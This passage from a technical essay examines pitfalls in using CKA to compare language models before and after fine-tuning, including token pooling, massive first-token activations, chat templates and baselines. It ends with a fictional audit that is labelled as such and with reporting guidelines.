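| A random sample of tokens | The same, and the sample may miss the changed positions altogether |
| The CLS token or the last token | Changes at all other positions |
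| The mean over tokens | Changes at a few positions, and how the model arranges tokens within a text |
| Answer tokens only | Changes in how the model represents the question |

*Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) stacks the activations from every token in every text except padding, the filler that brings texts in a batch to the same length. Merchant and colleagues instead sample 5,000 tokens at random.

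The model's architecture limits the choice of which tokens to read. In BERT, every token's activations can depend on the whole text. In a decoder model, which generates text one token at a time, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. So only the last token's activations can reflect the whole text, and the first token's activations reflect only that token.

A decoder model uses the activations at one position to predict the token at the next, so the activations that produce the first token of an answer are at the last position of the prompt. An analyst who starts reading at the first answer token will miss them.

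### How averaging dilutes a change

Mean pooling represents a text of *T* tokens by the average activation $\bar h=\tfrac1T\sum_t h_t$. If fine-tuning adds a vector δ to the activations at one position in 100, the average moves by δ/100.

The effect on CKA also depends on how much the averages vary between texts. Suppose every text has 100 tokens, and every unit has a variance of 1 across tokens and is uncorrelated with the other units. A local change adds a random vector at one fixed position, with a different vector for each text and a variance of 9 per unit. A text-wide change adds a random vector with a variance of 0.09 per unit to every token of a text. With many texts, the scores are as follows.

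| Tokens read | CKA after the local change | CKA after the text-wide change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The position with the local change | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Any other single position | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Every token | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Mean, if tokens in a text are unrelated | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Mean, if half the variance is common to the text | 0.998 | 0.85 |

Averaging shrinks the local change, but it also cancels much of the ordinary variation between tokens, which makes a text-wide change easier to see. Mean pooling can therefore make fine-tuning look milder or more drastic than a single token would. Tokens in real texts share a subject and style, so the last row is the more realistic of the two for the mean. In that row, the local change is almost invisible.

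If fine-tuning adds the same vector at one position in every text, mean-centring removes the change both from averages over tokens and from representations read at that position alone. Only a comparison that treats every token as a separate row can then detect the change, because the changed position differs from the other rows.

### The CLS token in Phang and colleagues

BERT-type models place a marker called the CLS token at the start of each input, and the classifier added for fine-tuning reads only that token's final activations. *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (Phang, Liu and Bowman, 2021) compares RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA before and after fine-tuning on twelve language-understanding tasks, using CKA computed on the CLS activations over each task's validation examples. All three models are small and old by current standards.

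In fine-tuned RoBERTa and ALBERT models, the early layers stayed similar to those of the untuned model, but the late layers were largely dissimilar to all of its layers. The late layers were also similar to one another, and removing them often made little difference to performance. For example, removing the top four layers of a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on Yelp reviews lowered its score only from 96.1 to 95.5. In ELECTRA, by contrast, the late layers mostly didn't resemble one another, and removing almost any number of them ruined performance. Phang and colleagues suspect this is because ELECTRA has a different pretraining objective.

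They also compared two ALBERT models fine-tuned on RTE from different random restarts, and found that the late layers were similar. But RTE has two labels, so the similarity may come only from two clusters that both models share.

These results don't show that RoBERTa and ALBERT change far more than BERT, whose second-to-last layer scored 0.84 in Merchant and colleagues' study, because the two studies read different tokens. In Phang and colleagues' models, the classifier's training signal reaches the network only through the CLS token, so the late layers can overwrite that token's activations with features useful for classification. Other tokens affect the classifier's output only through the information they pass to the CLS token. A random sample consists almost entirely of these other tokens, so its score could stay high even in the same model. The studies also used different texts, measures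 and pretrained models, so the gap between their scores can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

### Very large activations on the first token

In a decoder model, the first token can dominate the score even though it carries no information about the rest of the text. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a handful of activations in many such models are thousands of times larger than the rest. In one hidden state of LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. The paper calls an activation massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median.

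These activations occur in a few fixed units, which are units 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B. The tokens that have them vary by model.

| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
| --- | --- |
| First token only | LLaMA2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token and the first full stop or line break | LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-7B-Chat |
| First token, punctuation and some words such as "and" and "of" | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

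LLaMA2-7B and its fine-tuned chat version are in the same row, which suggests that fine-tuning can leave the pattern in place. A before-and-after comparison would then show the same outliers in both models.

The values of the massive activations carry almost no information about the text. Over 100 texts, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. The model's accuracy depends on these activations, but not on how they vary between texts. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced them with their averages, mean accuracy on five benchmarks was unchanged at 69%, but setting them to zero reduced it to 37%.

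Attention is the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. Later tokens direct much of their attention to the first token regardless of its meaning, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that this happens even when the first token isn't a special beginning-of-text marker. It also reports that the first token's hidden state is unusually large, while the keys and values that the attention mechanism computes from that state are unusually small. An analyst who computes CKA on values instead of hidden states may therefore miss this outlier.

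Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that one or two early blocks add the large activations, the middle layers leave them almost unchanged, and a few late blocks cancel them by adding the opposite values. In Llama 2 7B, they appear in layer 2 of 32 and disappear in layer 31. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise found that they emerge in a single layer and then keep a stable direction.

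This life cycle can distort a plot of CKA by layer. If both models share the outliers, CKA computed on all tokens could stay near 1 through the middle layers and fall in the last few only because the outliers are gone. The plot would then appear to show the common finding that fine-tuning changes the top layers most.

According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), the large activations appear once a single input channel of one feed-forward block passes a threshold. If so, fine-tuning might switch them on or off for some tokens by changing that channel slightly, which would change the similarity score far out of proportion to the change in the channel.

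Units that are large on many tokens cause a related problem. Sun, Chen and colleagues report that Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), who coined the term "rogue dimensions", found units in GPT-2's second-to-last layer with activations up to 3,000, and that these few units dominated several standard similarity measures. Leaving out the first token doesn't solve this if the units are also large on other tokens. Recomputing the similarity score without the few highest-variance units shows whether those units determine the score.

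### One percent of the rows

Suppose a layer has 4,096 units and 1% of the rows are first tokens. Within each model, all first tokens share one vector of length 1,000. The other rows have a variance of 1 in every unit and are unrelated between the two models. Write *p* for the share of first tokens, *N* for the length of their vector and *u* for its direction. With many rows, each model's covariance matrix is

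$$\Sigma=(1-p)\,I+p(1-p)N^2\,uu^{\top}.$$

The ordinary tokens contribute a variance of 0.99 in every direction, and the first tokens add 9,900 in one direction. The covariance between the models comes only from the first tokens, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{9900^2}{9900.99^2+4095\times0.99^2}\approx0.9998.$$

Without the first tokens, CKA is 0. The score of 0.9998 means only that both models give the first token a special vector.

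Vectors shorter than 1,000 can also affect the score. An ordinary row in this example has a length of about 64.

| Length of the shared first-token vector | Linear CKA of otherwise unrelated models |
| --- | --- |
| 64 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.70 |
| 300 | 0.993 |
| 1,000 | 0.9998 |

In the example, the first-token vector is about 16 times as long as an ordinary one. The ratio is larger in LLaMA2-7B, which also has 4,096 units per layer. If its ordinary activations are roughly normally distributed, a median magnitude of 0.2 implies a typical vector length of about 19, and the largest single activation is about 140 times that.

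Debiased CKA doesn't solve this problem, because the overlap comes from pairs of different first tokens and persists however many rows there are. Scaling every row to a length of 64 helps only partly, because the first tokens still share one direction, which gives the 0.29 in the table. The whole-document shuffle from the previous section reveals the problem if it keeps each document's tokens in order. First tokens then still line up with first tokens, so the score stays near 0.9998.

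The first token can also distort comparisons of mean-pooled representations. If its vector has norm *N*, it contributes a vector of length *N*/*T* to the average of a text with *T* tokens. When all texts have the same length, this contribution is constant and centring removes it. But if *N* is 1000, and half the texts have 50 tokens and half have 200, the contributions have lengths of 20 and 5. Two models will then have a CKA of about 0.999 even if their representations of the other tokens are unrelated, because the score mostly reflects text length.

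Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found the effect with cosine similarity, which has no centring step. In the decoder models, averaging over all tokens gave a similarity of about 1.000 for nearly any two words, including random pairs. The study therefore leaves out the first position.

Leaving it out didn't make CKA behave as expected in that study. For Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base, CKA in the middle layers was 0.013 to 0.015 between the trained models and 0.81 to 0.82 between untrained copies. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few very large dimensions in the trained models. The small sample may explain the rest. The similarity analysis uses 24 pairs of concepts, or at most 48 inputs. With so few inputs, ordinary CKA between unrelated, evenly spread representations of these models' widths would be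 about 0.94 by chance. A few dominant dimensions would lower the trained models' effective dimension, and therefore the CKA expected by chance.

Punctuation and common words can also have massive activations, so excluding tokens by activation norm is safer than excluding them by position. One could drop a token from both models' data if its norm is more than ten times the median in either model, and report how many tokens were dropped. The analyst should also compare the dropped tokens' norms before and after fine-tuning, since a change may be a real effect.

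### Pooling over text that the model writes

The pooling rule can greatly affect scores even after an analyst has dealt with outliers. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-14B 1,024 picture captions, asked it to imagine each scene, and recorded its final-layer activations over the 128 tokens it wrote for each caption. They clipped extreme values and used debiased CKA to compare the results with an image model's representations of the pictures.

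| Representation of each caption | Debiased CKA with the image model |
| --- | --- |
| Mean over generated tokens | 0.41 |
| Largest value of each unit over generated tokens | 0.35 |
| Attention-weighted mean over generated tokens | 0.29 |
| Best single generated token | 0.29 |
| Mean over prompt tokens | 0.18 |

The first four rows use the same model and text, so the gap between 0.29 and 0.41 is due to pooling alone. Averaging over the generated text helped because different stretches of it captured different parts of the scene. For the prompt, averaging did no better than the best tokens near the end. Wang and colleagues point out that the representations of early prompt tokens contain no information from later tokens, so including them in the average can dilute the information.

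To test whether averaging helps only by reducing noise, they also added random noise to the averaged vectors. Debiased CKA between correctly paired captions and pictures was higher without the noise. Ordinary CKA rose when they added noise, so it is useless for this test. It rose because noise spread over all units increases the effective dimension, which raises the chance level described in the previous section. Ordinary CKA may therefore give a noisy single token a higher score than a cleaner average, so comparisons of pooling rules need the debiased version.

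These results don't establish that mean pooling is best for studying fine-tuning. The scores measure agreement with an image model, and a pooling rule that captures a scene's content well may miss a change that fine-tuning made at a single position. Wang and colleagues did no fine-tuning, and Phang and colleagues read only the CLS token. The analyst can compare the rules on the two models being studied. Once every token's activations are saved, each rule needs only a new average or selection, with no further runs of either model.

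### Why both models should read the same text

If the base model and the fine-tuned model each generate their own continuation of a prompt, the rows of the two matrices do not correspond. Token 40 might be the name of a city in one continuation and a comma in the other. Pooling each continuation into one vector restores one row per prompt, but the score then mixes differences in what the models wrote with differences in how they represent text. Even a base model compared with itself could score below 1 if it sampled two different continuations of each prompt.

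In Wang and colleagues' study, the source of the text affected how well a language model's representations agreed with the image model's. The researchers had Qwen3-14B and the smaller OLMo3-7B-Think read their own text and each other's. When Qwen3 read its own text, agreement kept improving as the researchers averaged over more tokens. When it read OLMo3's text, agreement rose and then fell. Wang and colleagues suggest that the later tokens contained claims inconsistent with what Qwen3 had learned. For example, OLMo3 placed Dublin's Poolbeg power station in Ontario. OLMo3's representations, however, agreed better with the image model's when OLMo3 read Qwen3's text than when it read its own.

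Using a fixed text solves the matching problem, but it still matters who or what wrote the text. Text written by either the base or the fine-tuned model is typical of that model but may be unusual for the other. It is best to run both models on both sets of continuations and report a similarity score for each set. If the score is 0.95 on the base model's text and 0.70 on the fine-tuned model's, the two models differ mainly on the kind of text that fine-tuning taught the model to write. Another option is text from a third source, such as the maths solutions that Chan and colleagues took from a separate model.

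Comparing each model on its own continuations makes sense if the goal is to measure how much the models' internal states differ in actual use. The name of the resulting measure should make this clear, because it does not measure the change in weights alone.

### Chat templates and preambles

Chat models take input in a template that marks the start and end of each turn and often includes a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the user's message. Base models usually take plain text. Giving each model its usual format therefore changes the input as well as the weights.

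Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, measured how much a system prompt alone changes a model's activations when the weights stay the same. They ran 100 queries through 17 instruction-tuned models, without a system prompt and with each of 20 different ones, and kept the chat template fixed. They then computed CKA between each model's activations with and without each system prompt, and counted the layers where the average fell below 0.95.

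| Type of system prompt | Share of layers with CKA below 0.95 |
| --- | --- |
| Persona, such as a Shakespearean actor | 50.3% |
| Output format, such as bullet points | 44.5% |
| Subject expertise | 26.2% |
| Safety | 7.3% |
| Minimal, such as "You are an AI." | 4.9% |

These are averages over the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In LLaMA-3.1-70B, persona prompts pushed 81.5% of layers below the threshold. Prompt length doesn't explain the pattern, since safety prompts averaged 15.0 tokens and persona prompts 13.8.

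The exact shares may be inaccurate. Usama and Chang used ordinary CKA and computed it separately for each query over that query's tokens. Each comparison therefore has few rows relative to the width of the representations, which raises the scores and probably makes the effect of the prompts look smaller than it is. If the rows include a first token with massive activations, the scores will rise further, by different amounts in different models. The paper doesn't explain how it matches tokens when a system prompt makes the input longer. It reports a baseline CKA of 0.997 ± 0.003 under identical prompts and puts the threshold about 300 standard deviations below that, but its own figures give a gap of about 16 standard deviations.

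A CKA score near 1 also doesn't mean that a prompt had no effect. At every layer, a linear classifier could identify the type of system prompt from the difference in activations with at least 85% accuracy, even where CKA was close to 1. Part of the reason may be that CKA mean-centres the activations, which removes a vector added to every token of a query, while the classifier can still use that vector.

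The analyst can separate the effect of the template from the effect of training by running both models on the same message with and without the template, and comparing only the message's tokens.

| Comparison | What differs |
| --- | --- |
| Base and fine-tuned model, both on plain text | Weights |
| Base and fine-tuned model, both on templated text | Weights |
| Fine-tuned model on plain and on templated text | Input |
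| Base model on plain text, fine-tuned model on templated text | Weights and input |

The first two comparisons can give different scores, and both are valid. Fine-tuning may have changed how the model handles templated text specifically, which would make the plain-text score higher. The templated score may also be low because the base model's pretraining data contained few or none of the template's markers, so its activations for them are more or less arbitrary. Reading only the message tokens removes the markers' rows, but the markers still affect the message tokens' activations through attention.

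The template can also move the first-token outlier. On plain text without a beginning-of-text marker, the first word of the message may have the massive activation. In a template, a marker takes the first position and the same word gets ordinary activations. Suppose the base model reads a 100-token message as plain text, the fine-tuned model reads it in a template, and the two models agree perfectly on every message token except the first. With the dimensions from the worked example, CKA is about 0.006. The outlier is in only one of the matrices, so it makes nearly identical models look unrelated, which is the opposite of the shared outlier's effect.

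Software can add a preamble without the analyst noticing. For example, the official template for Qwen2.5's chat models inserts a default system prompt when the user supplies none. The surest way to check that the inputs match is to print the exact tokens each model receives.

### When the tokens themselves differ

A fine-tuned model normally keeps its base model's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. If developers add tokens or replace the tokeniser, the same sentence can produce a different number of rows in each model's matrix, and row 12 of one may no longer correspond to row 12 of the other.

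Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, faced this problem with independently trained models. They match each token in one model with the token in the other that ends at the same character or, if there is none, with the next token to end. If one tokeniser splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able", and the other into "unbeliev" and "able", this rule matches both "un" and "believ" with "unbeliev". The rule suited their purpose of learning a map from one model's activations to the other's. For a similarity score, keeping only the tokens that end at exactly the same character is safer. Otherwise, matching "un" with "unbeliev" compares an activation computed from two letters of the word with one computed from eight, and any difference between them may come from the extra letters.

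## Testing whether a conclusion survives other inputs

An analyst who has chosen suitable texts, enough of them, and sensible token positions has only one score from one set of inputs. Several studies measure how well similarity scores carry over from one dataset to another. These studies compare different models with one another, so their results apply only indirectly to fine-tuning.

### How well scores transfer between datasets

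In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues computed linear CKA for every pair of 64 image models on each of 23 image datasets, giving 2,016 scores per dataset. The scores from two datasets had an average Pearson correlation of 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124 across pairs of datasets. At that average, the scores on one dataset account for about 57% of the variation in the scores on another.

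Consistency depended on the training objective and only a little on architecture. It was highest among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions, and lowest when one model had learned from captioned images and the other from labelled ones. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions teach a model particular categories, and that the resulting features generalise poorly to images outside those categories. If so, fine-tuning on a labelled task could make similarity scores more dependent on the inputs, but the study did not test this.

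The results also depended on the dataset. Results from datasets of everyday objects mostly agreed with one another, while those from aircraft photographs and medical scans agreed with almost no others. Fine-tuning data is often just as specialised as these images.

Ciernik and colleagues conclude that similarities rarely transfer between datasets, yet they also describe the ordering of model pairs as largely consistent. Both can be true because a correlation between datasets ignores the overall level of the similarity scores. If three pairs score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 on one dataset and 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50 on another, the correlation is exactly 1. But a claim that fine-tuning barely changed a model depends on the level, so a high correlation doesn't show that the claim holds on other datasets.

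Other work also finds that rankings are more stable than scores. Brown, Shapiro and colleagues (2024) report in *Wild Comparisons* that similarity changes when the inputs come from a shifted distribution or from one part of the training distribution, but that relative similarities change little. In the macaque brain recordings analyzed in *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026), restricting the data to certain classes of images changed the measured distance, but the sampling error shrank with more data in much the same way.

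### Language models on four probe sets

*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) tests whether language models with similar representations cooperate better. Potter, Eisape and colleagues paired 23 models in all 276 combinations, including each model with itself, and had each pair play games. In one, a model gives a one-word clue and its partner guesses the word. In another, each model demands a share of a dollar, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than a dollar. The researchers measured similarity at the last token of each text in four probe sets.

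| Probe set | Texts | Rise in correct guesses per unit of CKA | Rise in dollar-game earnings per unit of CKA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WikiText (encyclopedia text) | 1,000 | 88.2% | 29.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 58.0% | 15.3% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 1,000 | 63.3% | 16.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 59.4% | 13.7% |

The similarity scores from GSM8K and WikiText agreed relatively poorly, but more similar pairs did better in both games with either probe set, so the direction of the effect held when the inputs changed. The size of the effect is harder to compare. Potter and colleagues report no difference in effect size between probe sets, although the WikiText estimate for the dollar game is about twice the others. An effect measured as a percentage per unit of CKA also depends on how widely the scores spread on each probe set.

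*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compares 14 language models on reasoning problems, 200 from each of four benchmarks. The models looked more alike on the problems that most of them failed. The average CKA between models was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved.

| Benchmark | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
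| --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | +0.110 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.084 |
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | +0.007 |
| GSM8K | −0.122 |
| All four pooled | +0.067 |

The four separate gaps average only 0.02, well below the pooled gap. The hard and easy sets may well contain different proportions of each benchmark. If so, part of the pooled gap would be due to the mix of questions rather than their difficulty. Usama and Chang also found a CKA of 0.912 on the problems that every model solved, but there were only five of these, so the chance level is somewhere between 0.25 and 1.

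### Why these results apply only indirectly to fine-tuning

These studies compare models with different training histories, and none compares a model with its own fine-tuned version. The similarity scores in these studies vary widely, from 0.106 to 0.92 on WikiText in Potter and colleagues' work. Several fine-tuned versions of one base model might all score between 0.85 and 0.95 against it, and a change of inputs can more easily reorder scores that are this close together.

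Suppose similarity scores vary between pairs of unrelated models with a standard deviation of 0.15, and each dataset adds its own variation with a standard deviation of 0.085. The correlation between scores on two datasets is then 0.0225/(0.0225 + 0.0072), or about 0.76, close to the average for image models. If fine-tuned models' similarity to the base varies with a standard deviation of only 0.05, the same dataset effects reduce the correlation to about 0.26. Dataset effects may be smaller for closely related models, but only a test on those models can show whether they are.

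A conclusion about a single model can hold across several datasets. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) computed CKA between neighbouring layers of LLaMA2-7B-Chat and found a marked shift between layers 8 and 14 on every dataset tested. The comparison was between layers of one model, not between versions of it before and after fine-tuning. Agreement between datasets can't rule out an artefact they all share. If every dataset includes first tokens with massive activations, they may all give the same misleadingly high similarity score.

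### Better yardsticks than chance

A fine-tuned model starts as a copy of its base, so the similarity between the two nearly always exceeds the shuffled baseline. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, and a pair with a debiased CKA of 0.30 and a pair with 0.99 could both have that p-value.

Untrained models don't provide a useful lower limit either. In Usama and Chang's study, randomly initialised models had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, while trained models averaged only 0.612. Four other comparisons are more informative.

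#### A second run with a different seed

The seed-to-seed baseline uses two fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seed, which controls things such as the order of the examples and the starting weights of a new classifier. The analyst compares the two fine-tuned models on the same texts used for the before-and-after comparison.

A simple model helps with reading the result. Suppose each direction has a variance of 1 in the base model. Fine-tuning adds activations with variance *s* that are the same in every run, and activations with variance *r* that are specific to one run, all uncorrelated with the rest. Then

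$$\mathrm{CKA}(\text{base},\text{run})=\frac{1}{1+s+r},\qquad \mathrm{CKA}(\text{run 1},\text{run 2})=\left(\frac{1+s}{1+s+r}\right)^2.$$

If fine-tuning has no consistent effect, *s* is 0 and the seed-to-seed score is the square of the before-and-after score. A before-and-after score of 0.90 would then mean a seed-to-seed score of 0.81, because each run has moved away from the base in its own direction. So the seed-to-seed score can be lower than the before-and-after score even when fine-tuning has a consistent effect. In this simplified model, dividing the square root of the seed-to-seed score by the before-and-after score gives 1 + *s*. Real changes rarely fit the model exactly, so the result is only a guide.

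Including failed runs in the baseline can make fine-tuning look more repeatable than it is. Du and Nguyen (2023), in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned large versions of BERT and RoBERTa on small datasets with 20 seeds. At higher learning rates, 9 to 13 of the 20 runs did no better than always guessing the most common label. Measured by CKA, the failed runs differed less from one another than the successful runs did, which fits earlier evidence that vanishing gradients leave failed runs close to their starting weights.

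It also matters whether the seeds vary pretraining or fine-tuning. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) counted a change as detectable only if it exceeded the average distance between BERT models pretrained from different seeds. They deleted directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those of lowest variance. CKA did not cross the threshold until 97% of the directions were gone. By then, the accuracy of a classifier reading sentiment from the layer had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Separate pretraining runs are likely to differ far more than two fine-tuning runs from one base, so a threshold based on them is too high for measuring the effects of fine-tuning.

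A seed baseline is also useful when two runs differ in one factor. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) computes CKA between models fine-tuned on clean data and on noisy data, and treats a low value as definitive evidence of altered structure. Two clean runs with different seeds would also score below 1, so only the further drop below their score is evidence of the noise's effect.

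*Logic Before Language* (2026) reports a different kind of stability. The patterns of similarity between a model's own layers correlated above 0.99 across three seeds. Much the same layers therefore resemble each other in each run, but two runs could share that pattern and still represent the same texts differently.

#### A control run on generic text

Any further training changes a network's representations. To measure this effect, the analyst trains the base model on generic text, using the same number of steps, optimiser and learning rate as the fine-tuning, then measures how similar the resulting representations are to the base model's. If the similarity on task text is 0.91 for this control and 0.90 for the fine-tuned model, training on the task changed the representations only slightly more than training on generic text did.

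A matched run can also isolate the effect of one part of the training recipe. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) post-trained Llama-3-8B on augmented text and compared each resulting model with the base model at the final layer. Models trained with dictionary-based augmentation had a lower average CKA with the base model than their matched "vanilla" models did, although the effect varied by part of speech.

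#### Two samples of the same corpus

One way to measure how much the before-and-after score depends on the particular texts is to split a corpus into two halves with no documents in common and compute the score on each. Du and Nguyen ran a similar test with four half-size samples of each test set and found very little variation. But two such samples share about half their texts on average, which makes their scores more alike. For a simple average, two separate halves would typically differ about 1.4 times as much. All the samples were also the same size, so the test could not detect the upward bias that comes from having few inputs.

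#### A change of known size

Because CKA can miss a large loss of information, a high score is more convincing if the same measurement falls when the model has definitely changed. Klabunde and colleagues included such cases in the *ReSi* benchmark. They trained groups of models with increasing amounts of data augmentation, then checked whether each measure rated models from the same group as more alike than models from different groups. An analyst studying fine-tuning can save copies of the model at several points in training, or train one for much longer. If the score stays near 1 for a copy that behaves very differently from the original model on the task, the measurement is too insensitive to support a claim of no change.

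### The full procedure

1. State the question and the layer before computing anything, along with the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Choose at least one set of task text and one of generic text, matched in length and format. A second generic corpus is worth adding. None of the texts should appear in the training data of the fine-tuned model or the control run.
3. Take the same number of independent documents from each corpus, and the same number of tokens from each document.
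4. Give both models exactly the same tokens, fix the positions to read, and leave out first tokens and any others with extreme activations.
5. Compute debiased CKA for each corpus, with an interval that comes from leaving out groups of documents. Deconfounded CKA can be a supplement if the claim is about what the models learned from training.
6. Subtract the task score from the generic score, then compute the same gap for the control run and for every seed. The gap should also exceed the differences between halves of one corpus and between two generic corpora.
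7. Repeat the calculation with a second pooling rule, such as the last token if the first pass used the mean.

For step 6, the most useful single number is the gap after fine-tuning minus the gap after the control run:

$$G=\big(\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{generic}}-\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{task}}\big)_{\text{fine-tuned}}-\big(\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{generic}}-\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{task}}\big)_{\text{control}}.$$

Here each CKA compares the named model with the base. If task text is more sensitive to any further training, both gaps will be large and *G* will be near 0. Three fine-tuning runs and one control run are enough for a first answer. The extra training may cost too much for a large model. The analyst can then still do the steps that need only the two existing models, but should leave out any claim that depends on the missing runs.

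### An invented audit

This example and its numbers are fictional. A company fine-tunes a language model to answer complaint letters and compares it with the base model at layer 20, which is 4,096 units wide. The company runs both models on 500 Wikipedia paragraphs of varying length, averages the activations over all tokens, and computes ordinary CKA. It gets 0.98 and concludes that fine-tuning barely changes the model.

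An auditor changes one choice at a time and keeps each change.

| Setting | CKA between base and fine-tuned model |
| --- | --- |
| As published | 0.98 |
| Without first tokens and other extreme activations | 0.94 |
| Debiased estimator | 0.90 |
| 500 held-out complaint letters instead of Wikipedia | 0.71 |
| Last token instead of the mean | 0.55 |

The size of each drop depends on the order of the steps. Switching to the letters lowers the score by 0.19 with the debiased estimator, but would have lowered it by only about 0.1 with the ordinary estimator if both corpora have an effective dimension of 400. Reporting the score for every combination of choices is safer than attributing a separate drop to each choice.

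The auditor then returns to the mean over tokens and adds the yardsticks, which required two more training runs.

| Comparison (debiased CKA) | Wikipedia | Complaint letters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base and fine-tuned model | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Base and control run | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Two fine-tuning runs with different seeds | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The gap between the corpora is 0.19 after fine-tuning and 0.02 after the control run, so *G* is 0.17. Each before-and-after score has a standard error of about 0.01, and the scores for two halves of the same corpus differ by at most 0.02. If the change on the letters were entirely specific to each run, the seed-to-seed score would be about 0.71², or 0.50. The actual score is 0.81, so most of the change is consistent between runs. With the last token, the fine-tuned model scores 0.86 on Wikipedia and 0.55 on the letters, so the gap is in the same direction.

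Unlike the complaints, the Wikipedia paragraphs don't begin with a greeting or end with a signature, so fine-tuning may have changed how the model represents greetings and signatures rather than complaints. The auditor tests three more sets of texts to check.

| Texts | Subject | Format | Debiased CKA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complaint letters | Complaints | Letter | 0.71 |
| Thank-you letters | Thanks | Letter | 0.74 |
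| The same complaints, rewritten as reports | Complaints | Paragraph | 0.87 |
| News paragraphs | News | Paragraph | 0.89 |

The low scores come much more from the letter format than from the subject. Letters may score low only because they vary more along directions that fine-tuning changed in all text. To check this, the auditor fits one linear map from base to fine-tuned activations on paragraphs and letters together, using only the 50 directions of greatest variance. On held-out documents, the map leaves 6% of the variance unexplained for paragraphs and 21% for letters, so a single linear change describes the letters less well.

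The company can now say that fine-tuning consistently changed how layer 20 represents letters, and that it changed how the layer represents ordinary paragraphs slightly more than further training on generic text did. The company still can't say whether the change made the answers better or worse.

### Patterns that separate real changes from artefacts

No single row of this table settles the matter, but several that point the same way make a strong case.

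| Pattern | Likely reading |
| --- | --- |
| Every seed shows the gap, and the control run does not | A consistent effect of training on the task |
| One linear map fits generic text well and task text poorly | The model processes task text differently |
| The gap grows as fine-tuning continues | A real effect, if the control run's gap stays small |
| The gap narrows steadily as the number of texts rises | Bias from too few inputs |
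| The control run shows the same gap | Task text is sensitive to any further training |
| The gap disappears without a few texts or tokens | Outliers, or a rare feature that fine-tuning affected |
| Two generic corpora differ by as much as task and generic text | Ordinary variation between corpora |
| The gap appears only when the models receive different templates | A difference in the input |
| The gap appears at the last token but not in the mean | Possibly a real change at one position, which averaging hides |

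A second measure helps when similarity scores are high. Du and Nguyen found that measures of instability disagreed more when the fine-tuned models were more alike. Orthogonal Procrustes distance is the difference that remains after the best rotation of one representation onto the other. In Ding and colleagues' deletion test, it crossed its threshold when about 85% of the directions had been deleted, earlier than CKA did. If Procrustes distance suggests a change that CKA doesn't, the analyst should report both results.

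### What to report, and how to read a paper that leaves it out

| What the report should state | How to read the score if it is missing |
| --- | --- |
| Source of the texts, their format, and whether either model trained on them | As a result about unknown inputs, which can't support a general claim |
| Number of documents and tokens, layer width and estimator | As possibly too high |
| Token positions, exclusions and pooling rule | As unsafe to compare with scores from other papers |
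| Exact template each model received | As possibly an effect of the input |
| Number of runs, and how many failed | As a result about one run |
| Intervals and at least one yardstick | As having no scale for "small" or "large" |
| Scores for each layer, or the rule for combining them | As possibly hiding a change in a few layers |

The rule for combining layers can change the highest possible score. Potter and colleagues average CKA over every pairing of layers, so their phi-4 model scores only 0.92 when compared with itself. On that scale, a before-and-after score of 0.90 would be close to the maximum.

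A CKA of 1, the maximum, means that the texts' activations kept the same arrangement relative to one another. The activations could still have rotated, changed in overall scale or shifted by a constant. Papers also differ in how they interpret this value, and *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) takes it to mean that fine-tuning left the layer's representation unchanged.

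A paper that omits details about its inputs can still support some of its conclusions. *SliceFine* (2025), on a method that fine-tunes only a small slice of a network's weights, compares models before and after training on six language tasks. As the slice grows, CKA in the final layer stays high for MRPC and QQP but falls for SST-2 and CoLA, and *SliceFine* infers that the last two tasks need broader changes. However, MRPC and QQP contain sentence pairs, while SST-2 and CoLA contain single sentences. If each model was scored on its own task's texts, the inputs could account for part of the difference between tasks. The fall in CKA within SST-2 is better evidence than the difference between tasks, provided all the SST-2 scores were computed on the same texts.

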